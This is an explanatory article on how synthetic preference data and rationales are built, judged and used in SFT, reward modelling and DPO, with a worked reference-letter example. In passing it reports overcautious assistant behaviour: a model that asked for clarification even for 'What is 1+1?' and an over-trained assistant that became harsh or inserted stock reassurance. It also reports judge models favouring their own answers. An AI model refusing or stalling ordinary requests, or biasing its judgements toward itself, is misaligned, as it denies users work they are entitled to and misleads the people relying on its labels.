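# Synthetic preference data with written rationales: how it is made, how humans check it, and whether the explanations change what models learn

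## Preference data, rationales and how models are trained on them

Preference data is training data that shows a language model which of two responses to give. Each item, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers use this data in post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Some datasets also include rationales, which are written explanations of why the chosen response is better.

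People labelled the early datasets. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used human judgements of model outputs to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Language models now do much of the labelling. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), most of the popular datasets for one common family of training methods are synthetic, with a strong model rating other models' outputs and picking the best. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of public preference pairs from more than 40 sources, and in over 99% of them a language model wrote the prompt, a response or both. People still label some datasets, such as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025), which has some 40,000 pairs gathered for NVIDIA from more than 6,400 annotators.

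### One record in full

The record below is an invention. It sets loyalty to a colleague against honesty to a stranger.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "My colleague Daniel is applying to manage trainees at another firm and wants a reference from me. Last year HR upheld a complaint that he harassed a trainee here. He has a family and I think he's learned from it. Write a warm letter that says he's excellent with junior staff and leaves the complaint out." |
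| Chosen response | "I can help with a reference, but I'd drop the line about junior staff, because the new firm would rely on it when it puts trainees under him. You could honestly send either of two letters. One confirms his post and dates and gives no opinion. The other praises the work you can vouch for, mentions the complaint and describes what he has done since. Here is a draft of the first." (A short draft follows.) |
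| Rejected response | "Of course! 'It is a pleasure to recommend Daniel. He is an outstanding mentor and junior colleagues thrive under him. I recommend him without reservation.'" |
| Label | The chosen response is better. |
| Values in conflict | Loyalty to Daniel and helpfulness to the user, against honesty to the new employer and the safety of its trainees. |
| Rationale | "The requested letter misleads the new employer on the point it most needs to know, and the trainees would bear the risk. The better response refuses that line and still gives the user a letter to send." |

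A bare preference pair has only the first four rows. Wang and colleagues also had annotators grade each pair on a scale from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and justify the grade in 10 to 50 words. The row on values is for value-conflict items, scenarios in which each available action serves one value but goes against another.

The California Supreme Court considered letters like the rejected one in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School Dist*. School districts had given a former employee "unreserved and unconditional praise" despite allegedly knowing of complaints about sexual misconduct with students. The court held that such letters could support a claim of fraud or negligent misrepresentation, though an employer who merely fails to mention something bad is ordinarily not liable to third parties. The duty not to misrepresent applies when there is "a substantial,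 foreseeable risk of physical injury", according to the ruling as quoted in Education Week (1997). The court reasoned that employers can easily comply. FindLaw's *Reference Letters* gives the two ways to do so, a "no comment" letter or a "full disclosure" letter, and the chosen response offers the user both.

Few people would defend the rejected letter, since it states something the user has good reason to think false. If it had instead been a warm letter that left out both the complaint and the junior staff, it might well have been legal, and a reader who thinks Daniel has been punished enough for his conduct could prefer it to the chosen response. In that case, the label would record only one of several defensible judgements.

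One of the two questions facing anyone who uses such data is whether the labels are right. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4, which labelled several well-known datasets, scored only 86.0% on RewardBench, a test of picking the better response, and that it favours its own writing. When a model supplied the labels, developers can have people judge a sample and measure how far the people and the model agree beyond chance.

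*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training on rationales may change how a model behaves. The team, at Claude's developer Anthropic, trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up a chance to act unethically. The misaligned-behaviour rate, the share of test runs in which the model took the action the test counts as wrong, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The team produced those transcripts by giving the assistant extra instructions, which may have changed more than the reasoning, so this comparison alone does not show that the reasoning caused the larger drop.

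### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest way to use the record is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which shows the model a prompt and one response and makes that response more probable. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ of the response, $y_{<t}$ the response tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training pushes down this quantity, the loss:

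$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token to which the model assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one assigned 0.9 adds 0.11. Lambert explains that pretraining on general text uses the same loss, but that in SFT developers mask the prompt so that the model learns to write responses and not to predict what users type.

In the running example, SFT uses only the prompt and the chosen response. The model practices offering honest letters but gets no signal that "I recommend him without reservation" would have been a mistake.

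### The Bradley-Terry model and reward models

Learning from both responses requires some account of how a judge comes to prefer one. Most methods borrow the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and puts the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write each strength as $e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is a score that can be any number, and divide top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$. The probability becomes

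$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where}\quad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give the first item the same 73% chance as scores of 102 and 101.

Giving each response a single score is convenient but rather crude, because one number has to cover both loyalty and honesty. Scores also can't represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) note in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* that real preferences may be circular in this way.

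A reward model puts Bradley-Terry to work. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score, $r_\phi(x, y)$, for a prompt and a response. Training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ so that the chosen response $y_c$ scores higher than the rejected response $y_r$:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to a frozen earlier copy of itself, called the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that without this penalty, the assistant can start producing text that the reward model never learned to score, or only a few high-scoring answers. InstructGPT went through the whole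 sequence of SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their derivation starts from the goal of the reinforcement-learning stage, which is to maximise reward $r$ minus the penalty for drift. For a given prompt, the model $\pi^*$ that does this best gives each response $y$ the probability

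$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{Z}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ is a sum over every possible response that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can afford to compute $Z$. But taking logs and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \log Z\big]$$

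and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term with $Z$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels. What remains is how far each response's log-probability has shifted from the reference model. Putting the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, and writing $s(y)$ for that shift, gives the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

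$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_c) - s(y_r)]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

- $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, both to the same prompt.
- $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model in training, given the prompt, assigns to the whole response $y$, which is the product of its token probabilities.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same probability under the frozen reference model, normally the model as SFT left it.
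- $\beta$ is a positive constant; a larger value holds the model closer to the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function from above, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

Training averages this loss over all the pairs in the dataset.

Take $\beta = 0.1$ and suppose that the two replies about Daniel have these log-probabilities partway through training:

| | Reference model | Model in training | Shift |
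|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −120 | −118 | +2 |
| Rejected response | −110 | −113 | −3 |

The last column holds $s(y_c)$ and $s(y_r)$, so the input to the logistic function is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The output is 0.622, and the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474. Before training, both shifts were zero and the loss was −log 0.5 = 0.693, so the model has improved on this pair. The pair's gradient has also shrunk. It is proportional to σ(−0.5) = 0.378, compared with 0.5 at the start, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model still has in the wrong order.

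After the update, the model is still about 150 times as likely to produce the misleading letter as the honest reply, since their log-probabilities are −113 and −118 and $e^5$ is roughly 148. DPO rewards a shift toward the chosen reply relative to the reference model, even if the rejected reply remains more probable. The loss would also be 0.474 if both log-probabilities had fallen, the chosen one by 5 and the rejected one by 10. Lambert calls this pattern preference displacement and reports that it often happens in practice. The lost probability must move to other replies, perhaps ones that don't appear in the data, though he adds that the effect of this is not well understood.

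Basic DPO also gives every pair equal weight, so a narrow preference between two decent letters counts as much as the choice between an honest letter and a false one.

### Where a rationale can sit

The three losses have no term for the rationale. In the reward model and in DPO, the label only determines which text is used as $y_c$, and the model has to infer what made that text better. Just and colleagues argue that this leaves too much unspecified. In UltraFeedback, a widely used synthetic dataset, the chosen responses average 1,305 characters and the rejected ones 1,124, while in another dataset, Orca, the chosen responses are shorter, at 784 characters against 978. A model could learn a rule about length from either dataset. From the record about Daniel, it might learn to avoid misleading third parties, or to offer two options whenever someone asks for one, and the loss would fall either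 way. A rationale could narrow down what the model learns, provided that it is included in the training text.

The rationale can come before the answer in the training data. The model then learns to write a rationale first, and when people use the model, it builds each answer on the rationale it has just written, including any mistakes in it.

The rationale can also go after the answer. The model has then completed its reply before it reaches the rationale, so the rationale can help only by changing the model's parameters during training. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, compared the two positions on multiple-choice questions, training three small models on rationales written by a larger one. On one set of common-sense questions, GPT-2 scored 63.1% after training on answers alone, 67.2% with the rationale before the answer and 70.9%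 with it after. Putting the rationale after the answer gave higher scores than putting it before in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained a small classifier to flag unsafe prompts and gained 4.0 percentage points by adding a one-sentence reason after the verdict. They still call the question of placement unsettled, and some safety classifiers reason before every verdict. In both experiments the answer was a single letter or word, so the results may not apply to full conversational replies.

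The effect of putting a rationale before or after the answer is easy to confuse with the effect of its content, because a rationale that someone writes before knowing the answer will differ from one written afterwards. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) removes that difference by using the same rationale, written with the correct answer in view, word for word in both positions. The rationale in the record about Daniel was also written with the answer known. It defends an existing label and doesn't necessarily describe how anyone arrived at it.

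A third place for the rationale is the response itself, as an explanation to the user. The chosen reply contains one, in the clause that begins "because the new firm would rely on it". SFT and DPO both train on this clause without any change to their formulas, since it is part of $y_c$. Kutasov and colleagues built a dataset of this sort from users' ethical dilemmas. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure and explains why the people who run the grid should make that decision.

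The rationale can also be a separate training target. Just and colleagues extend each record from $(x, y_c, y_r)$ to $(x, y_c, y_r, r)$, where $r$ now stands for the rationale, and add a term to the DPO loss for explaining the preference. The model sees the prompt and both responses and is trained to explain why the chosen one is better. Nobody asks for that comparison in ordinary use, so what the model learns from it matters only if it changes the model's replies.

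Finally, in synthetic document training, the reasons can appear in a document about the model, without a preference pair. Kutasov and colleagues generated blog posts, podcast transcripts and other texts that discuss the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. They also generated short stories about AI systems that act on it. For the running example, such a story could have an assistant receive the request about Daniel and a narrator describe why the assistant will not write the letter.

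An explanation to the user differs from a private reasoning trace, which is text that many models produce before they reply and that the user may never see. For the record involving Daniel, a trace might note that the user is fond of him, that the line about junior staff is misleading and that a plain letter would still be useful, but the chosen response contains none of this. Kutasov and colleagues switched such traces off in their transcripts of dilemmas, and by "reasoning" they mean what the assistant tells the user about its choice or advice. The fall from 15% to 3% therefore came from training on explanations addressed to the user, without private traces.

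## How language models generate preference pairs and labels

Producing many records like the one about Daniel takes a chain of language model calls. Pipelines differ, but most include the steps below.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Seeding prompts | Existing collections of user requests, or a list of topics or traits | Prompts |
| Sampling responses | Each prompt, with one or more models to answer it | Several candidate responses |
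| Producing the contrast | A deliberate difference between the models or their instructions | Responses that differ in quality |
| Labelling | A prompt, its responses and some criteria | Scores, or a choice of the better response |
| Filtering | Labelled pairs | Pairs that pass checks on quality and on the label |
| Removing duplicates | The surviving pairs | A smaller set without near-copies |

### Seeding the prompts

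The easiest way to get prompts is to reuse other people's datasets. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) took 63,967 prompts from six public collections. Reusing datasets can leak test questions into training. UltraFeedback includes every question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of whether models repeat common misconceptions, so a model trained on UltraFeedback may score well on TruthfulQA partly because it was trained on the questions. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, includes a version of the dataset without those questions in its list *preference datasets for dpo*.

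Models can also write the prompts. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used 42,496 requests that human testers wrote to tempt an assistant into harmful answers, and another 140,335 that a model generated from a few examples. Google DeepMind's interpretability team started from a short document listing traits it wanted Gemini 3 Flash to have. For each trait, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, invented a scenario in which the trait would matter and turned it into a user's message. A further model call criticised the message for realism. Showing this critic how a model answered without any special instructions helped, because if the answer was all platitudes, the critic could rewrite the message to force a more specific reply.

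Prompts made this way cover only situations where a trait is relevant, and users mostly ask for other things. The team's synthetic chats contained no tool calls, for example, and training on them sometimes made the model worse at using tools. Mixing in ordinary chat data helped a lot.

### Several models and a judge

Preference data requires different responses to the same prompt. For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues assembled 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B, and picked four at random to answer each prompt. They also added a randomly chosen principle, such as one about honesty, to each model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

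Using both strong and weak models is an easy way to get answers that differ in quality, but quality can then correlate with style. If all the best models wrote in bullet points, a reward model might learn to reward bullet points. The team therefore included several sizes from the same model family, so that similar styles would appear in both good and bad answers.

GPT-4, the judge model, received all four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It followed written descriptions of what each score meant and gave a rationale for each score. In a separate call for each answer, it wrote a critique and gave an overall score. The two steps produced scores and critiques for 255,864 responses, but no preference pairs. To make a pair, a developer has to reduce each response's scores to one number, then mark a higher-scoring response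 as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected.

Reducing the separate scores to a single preference loses much of the information in them. Suppose the misleading letter about Daniel scored 5 for instruction-following and 1 for honesty, and the honest reply scored 3 and 5. The honest reply wins on average, 4 to 3, but the pair doesn't record that it followed the instruction less well. Some developers go back to the separate scores. *MAPES* (Kim and Lee, 2026) assigned each UltraFeedback pair to the aspect on which the chosen response had the largest lead, and dropped pairs in which it led on none.

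### A judge with written principles

To make preference pairs for Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues first had an assistant answer harmful requests, criticise its own answers in light of a written principle, and revise them. They then fine-tuned a model on the revisions and had it write two responses to each prompt. Because both responses came from the same model under the same instructions, they differed only through the randomness of sampling, and some pairs must have been similar in quality.

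To label each pair, the team gave a separate feedback model the conversation, one principle, and the two responses as options A and B. One of the 16 principles was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The team drew a principle at random for each comparison and found that this gave a more robust reward model than using the same principle throughout. Training an assistant against a reward model built on such labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

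The label was a probability, not a verdict. If the feedback model gives the answers "A" and "B" the probabilities $P(A)$ and $P(B)$, the label is

$$p = \frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

and the reward model's loss, with $\Delta$ for the gap between its scores for A and B, becomes

$$L = -p\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

This loss is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, or $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The loss-minimizing gap is 0.41 for a label of 0.6 and 4.6 for a label of 0.99. With a hard label of 1, the loss keeps falling however large the gap gets. The team found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones.

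When the feedback model reasoned before answering, its reasoning usually settled on one option, so nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The team clamped them to between 0.4 and 0.6 because models trained without this limit gave more extreme responses. Too much training against the reward model made the assistant overly harsh, or led it to add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to most hostile prompts.

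### One model with and without a trait

A developer can also decide which response will be better before generating either. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the relevant trait in its system prompt and asked for an answer that showed the trait without exaggerating it or mentioning the document. The same model then refined the answer in a fresh conversation. For the rejected response, the team left the trait out of the system prompt. It also removed the system prompt from the training data so the trained model would learn to show the trait unprompted. For the request about Daniel, the trait might be "does not help to mislead third parties".

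This method needs no judge to choose a winner, but it assumes that the instructions changed how the model responded. A good model may well refuse to write the misleading letter even if it isn't told to refuse, so the team's critique stage checked that the rejected response did not closely match the trait. A less visible risk is that the two responses also differ in other ways. A response that has been revised may be longer or more polished, and DPO would reward that along with the trait. The team tried pairs like these with a variant of DPO and concluded that they weren't worth the extra effort over SFT on the chosen responses alone.

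### How judge models go wrong

When a judge model supplies the label, factors other than quality can affect its choice. The best studied are the order of the responses, their length and who wrote them.

Position bias is the easiest to detect, because swapping the order of two responses cannot change which is better. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of their verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges mostly favoured whichever summary appeared next to the article. The summaries in each pair were close in quality and length, and the team suggests that judges rely on position when they find few other differences.

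*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human verdicts, and measured how far each judge's rate of picking the first answer was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen picked one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Qwen also gave almost the same verdicts when asked again, so repeating a question does not reveal this bias.

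A low score on one task does not guarantee a low score on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 deviated by only 0.041 on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) also tested it on pairs of summaries. In 908 order-sensitive comparisons, it picked whichever summary came second both times in 794 and whichever came first both times in one.

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge about each pair in both orders and keep only the verdicts that agree, which can discard many pairs. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of older open models reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs. Judges choosing at random would reverse on half of them, so a rate above 50% means that these judges were following position. Treating every reversal as a tie removes that error, but it also removes any real preference the judge had on those pairs. Zarei and colleagues instead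 let judges answer "equal" and made them assess each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the orders by 44–65%.

The evidence on length is mixed. In the summary experiment, the longer text won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. When the team held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found a correlation below 0.011 between length and verdict for every judge on MT-Bench. Both studies used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b as judges, so the choice of judges can't fully explain the gap. The task probably matters. A longer summary can cover more of the article, so some of the 74% may reflect quality. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) warns that models trained on labels from a judge that favours length for its own sake can learn to write needlessly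 long answers.

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge that ranks its own answers first may be right. One solution is to subtract a trusted outside verdict from the judge's score, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) does. Another is to hold the answer fixed and vary the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the bias is

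$$D = \bar r_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

where $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rank from the model that wrote it and $\bar r_{\text{others}}$ the average rank from the other seven. First place is rank 1, so a positive $D$ means that the writer was more generous. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average.

Correcting for answer quality greatly changes which judges look biased. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges scored answers from other models in their own family and from other families, but never their own. Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so simply comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look biased by 16 percentage points and Yi not at all. When the team compared different judges on the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points, and the four families ranged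 from 3.4 to 8.4. Familiarity may partly explain the bias. Judges assigned roughly twice the probability per token to text from their own family, and adjusting for this removed 61% of the effect, though this correlation doesn't show the cause.

Other experiments found no such bias, or a bias in the opposite direction. Zarei and colleagues saw no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries. *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference ranging from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, so some judges underrated their own answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, which removed differences in writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told whose selection it was, but labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even when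 the label was false. The sensible precautions are to hide who wrote each response and to use a judge from a model family that supplied none of them.

UltraFeedback did not take the second precaution. GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the 17 models that wrote answers. Four of those models were drawn for each prompt, so GPT-4 must have graded its own answer on nearly a quarter of the prompts.

### Errors in UltraFeedback's labels

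The best-known fault in UltraFeedback was that some poor responses had an overall score of 10, the maximum, for reasons unrelated to GPT-4's judgement. Argilla found the fault when it sorted the responses by overall score and saw that some at the top had highly negative critiques. It narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples, and the fault also affected the data used for Zephyr, a popular open chatbot. The critiques were useful here apart from any role in training, because the false scores would have been much harder to recognise without them.

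Argilla's first cleaned version ranks responses by the average of the four aspect scores instead of the overall score. A later version drops the TruthfulQA prompts, and another pairs each chosen response with every rejected one instead of a random one. Cui and colleagues found some evidence in favor of the aspect scores. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons kept out of training, a reward model built with the aspect scores matched human preferences 65.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for one built with the overall scores. The two models performed almost equally on three other sets.

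Even with the arithmetic corrected, it is unclear what the labels mean. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 random pairs with other models. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with 73.0% and 74.6% of the labels, while a scorer trained to judge safety agreed with 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The paper concludes that the labels express one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, and the four aspects GPT-4 rated did indeed leave out safety. I think the evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because agreement so close to 50% suggests that the labels have little to do with safety rather than that they oppose it.

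### Filtering and removing duplicates

Filters remove some of the labelled pairs. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five open preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the model scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher on the fifth, a dataset of code, perhaps because a syntax error is easier to spot than a slightly worse explanation. Not all the disagreements are labelling mistakes, because the reward model also makes errors and some pairs contain nearly identical responses.

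The team then built a new dataset from all five. It kept pairs that had well-written prompts, labels that matched the reward model's scores, and a chosen response above a minimum score. It also removed duplicates, because the largest dataset, TuluDPO, already contained much of UltraFeedback. This left 170,000 pairs. A Llama model trained on them averaged 54.2% over 14 benchmarks, barely above the 54.0% from TuluDPO, and it got worse at following instructions.

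Filtering preference pairs individually can unbalance a dataset. In this case, the filter had reduced the share of requests for information by about 20 percentage points, while maths and coding took up more of the data. The team added 17,000 maths and coding pairs, then 3,000 information and reasoning pairs, accepting slightly worse prompts for the second group. The average rose to 56.0%, and the dataset was still 30% smaller than TuluDPO.

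### Combining human and machine labels

The finished dataset, UltraMix, includes human labels from HelpSteer and GPT-4 labels from UltraFeedback. The same reward model screened all of them, so UltraMix keeps a human label only if it is consistent with that model's scores.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines human and machine labelling more closely and on a far larger scale. People verified the labels on a small part of its 40 million pairs, and language models used these examples to guide their labelling and filtering of the rest. About 26 million pairs went into training. Constitutional AI had earlier divided the work by subject, using 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 machine comparisons for harmlessness.

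People can also write the reference rationales and let a model make the comparisons. *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) used a small set of 1,362 annotations from 27 people, who rated how respectful officers and drivers had been and explained why. Models then wrote rationales for the same stops. A judge model listed which elements of respect each rationale mentioned, such as an explanation or a mocking remark, and compared the list with that of the human rationale, without deciding who was right about the stop. The team used close matches as chosen responses and poor matches as rejected ones, and discarded the rest.

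### Faults that only show across the whole dataset

All the checks so far are done on one item or by comparing one prompt with another, so they miss a habit that is harmless in each response but far too common overall. Google DeepMind had this problem when it tried to teach a model "appropriate agency" with examples in which the assistant asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the prompt was "What is 1+1?".

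Like the record about Daniel, the data fit more than one rule. When every prompt is vague, "always ask" lowers the loss as much as "ask when the request is vague". Removing duplicate prompts would not have helped, because the requests could all differ while the responses shared one pattern.

The team now runs a three-step search over each finished dataset:

1. **Scan.** A language model reads batches of transcripts joined together and lists the structures, turns of phrase and behaviours that recur within each batch.
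2. **Cluster.** The lists go into one, which merges overlapping entries and keeps only patterns that came up in more than one scan.
3. **Autorate.** Each remaining pattern becomes a question for a model, which counts how often the pattern occurs in a larger sample, once by a loose standard and once by a strict one.

The search also found that synthetic documents about Gemini repeatedly used the same plot, in which a character criticised something the model had done, then suddenly realised the model was right. The team added this plot to a list of things for the generating model to avoid.

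It also used the search to investigate why the model did worse on a test in which the model plays a therapist and another model plays a client with delusions who tries to get the therapist to confirm them. The search showed that many training responses opened by validating the user's feelings. It seemed plausible that a model which always starts with sympathy would end up agreeing with the client.

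To find out, the team took two patterns that each appeared in more than 20% of the data: emotional validation, and direct openings that agree with or refute the user's premise in the first sentence. It retrained the model twice, each time removing the examples with one of the patterns. Direct openings fell from 52% of the model's responses to 41%, and validating openings from 26% to 20%. The delusion score hardly changed either time, so the suspicion about sympathy was wrong, at least for this model and this test. All the models trained on synthetic chats scored much better on the test than one trained without them.

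Removing the examples that displayed each habit left most of the habit in place. The detector may have missed some examples, or the ordinary chat data in the mixture may teach the same openings. The search also can't determine how common a pattern should be. Answering in the first sentence is often good practice, so someone still has to decide whether 52% is too much. But the delusion score did not reflect the change in the model's style, so a team that relied on such scores would not have known to consider the question.

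## How value-conflict dilemmas are generated and labelled

Pipelines that start from ordinary user requests produce few items like the record about Daniel. Most requests don't set one value against another, and when two answers to a request differ, one is often just more accurate or complete. Even examples of a single value can be scarce. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, searched six public preference datasets for pairs in which one response followed a given value clearly better than the other. They wanted 4,000 pairs for each of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, without using any pair twice, and had to drop 17 values for lack of data. A pair that illustrates a value may also not contain a conflict, since the more honest answer may be the kinder and more useful one too.

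Researchers who want conflicts therefore generate them on purpose. Liu and colleagues use a formal definition. A scenario has a description $d$ and a set $A$ of two actions, of which the agent must take exactly one. A value $v$ is a function that picks an action, $v(d, A)$. Two values conflict when they pick different ones:

$$v_1(d, A) \neq v_2(d, A)$$

If the user can only write the misleading letter or write no letter at all, they must choose between loyalty to Daniel and honesty. A letter that praises only the work they can vouch for might be acceptable under both values. Whether two values conflict therefore depends on the actions available, and a format with exactly two actions can create conflicts that an assistant writing freely would avoid.

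### From two values to a scenario

Most generators start with a pair of values and have a model invent a situation around it. The simplest way to choose the pair is at random. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier research extracted from Claude's conversations with users.

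Randomly paired values do not always obviously compete, so a generator can write a good dilemma that is labelled with the wrong values. One of the team's pairs was "task adherence" and "business optimization", and the model turned it into a request from someone about to address a company board. The user wants a paragraph saying that a move to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. The request does contain a conflict, but "honesty" seems a better name for one side of it than "business optimization".

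Researchers can also use theory to choose which values to set against each other. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic values in a circle, with similar aims side by side and conflicting aims on opposite sides. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) takes 12 pairs from opposite sides of this circle, such as power and universalism. This gives better grounds for expecting a conflict but covers far fewer situations.

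Liu and colleagues took all 2,145 possible pairs of their 66 values and removed 116 whose descriptions were too similar. They generated 20 scenarios for each remaining pair, about 40,600 in total, and kept the 11,188 that passed a quality filter. The similarity check probably removes little besides near-synonyms, since the same paper found a correlation of only 0.05 between the similarity of two values' descriptions and how training a model on one value changed its behaviour on the other.

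Zhang and colleagues had a model write the scenario as a user's question that an assistant could answer only by trading one value off against the other. The model then rewrote the question twice, once leaning strongly towards each value. A neutral version of the running example might be "Daniel wants a reference from me. What should I say about the complaint?" The prompt in the record leans towards loyalty, and its counterpart might come from someone who wants to warn every firm Daniel applies to. The leaning versions are harder for an assistant because the user has already decided what they want.

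Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 each wrote about a third of the questions, since the models tended towards different styles and topics. Together they produced over 410,000 usable questions, of which the team judged about 300,000 distinct enough to draw different answers from a model. The generating models and their safeguards blocked many requests for scenarios about biological and chemical dangers, so the set contains too few serious ones.

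Some researchers work in the opposite direction, starting with dilemmas that people have faced. In *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a model receives a real post, two options, and the benefits and drawbacks of each, and must name the "single most dominant core value" behind each option in one to four words. Realism is much less of a concern with this approach, but the conflict may not reduce to two values, and the prompt requires exactly one for each option.

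### The stress test of model specifications

Zhang and colleagues wrote their questions to find weak points in model specifications, the documents in which developers say how their models should behave. Twelve models answered every question: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.

The team then measured how far each answer favoured each value. Asking a model directly for a number gave inconsistent results, so Claude 4 Opus first wrote two scales for each question, one per value. A scale described seven ways of answering, from 0 for extreme opposition to the value to 6 for extreme support. A judge model then matched each answer to a point on both scales. If $r_i^{v}$ is the score of model $i$ for value $v$, the disagreement among a set of models $M$ on question $x$ is

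$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \text{STD}\big(\{r_i^{v}\}_{i \in M}\big)$$

The disagreement measure $D$ is the standard deviation of the models' scores for whichever value divided them more. The team counted disagreement as high when $D$ was at least 1.5, which means at least two models must be three or more points apart. If six models score 5 for honesty and the other six score 2, $D$ is exactly 1.5. If eleven score 3 and one scores 6, $D$ is only 0.83, so a single unusual score is rarely enough to reach the threshold.

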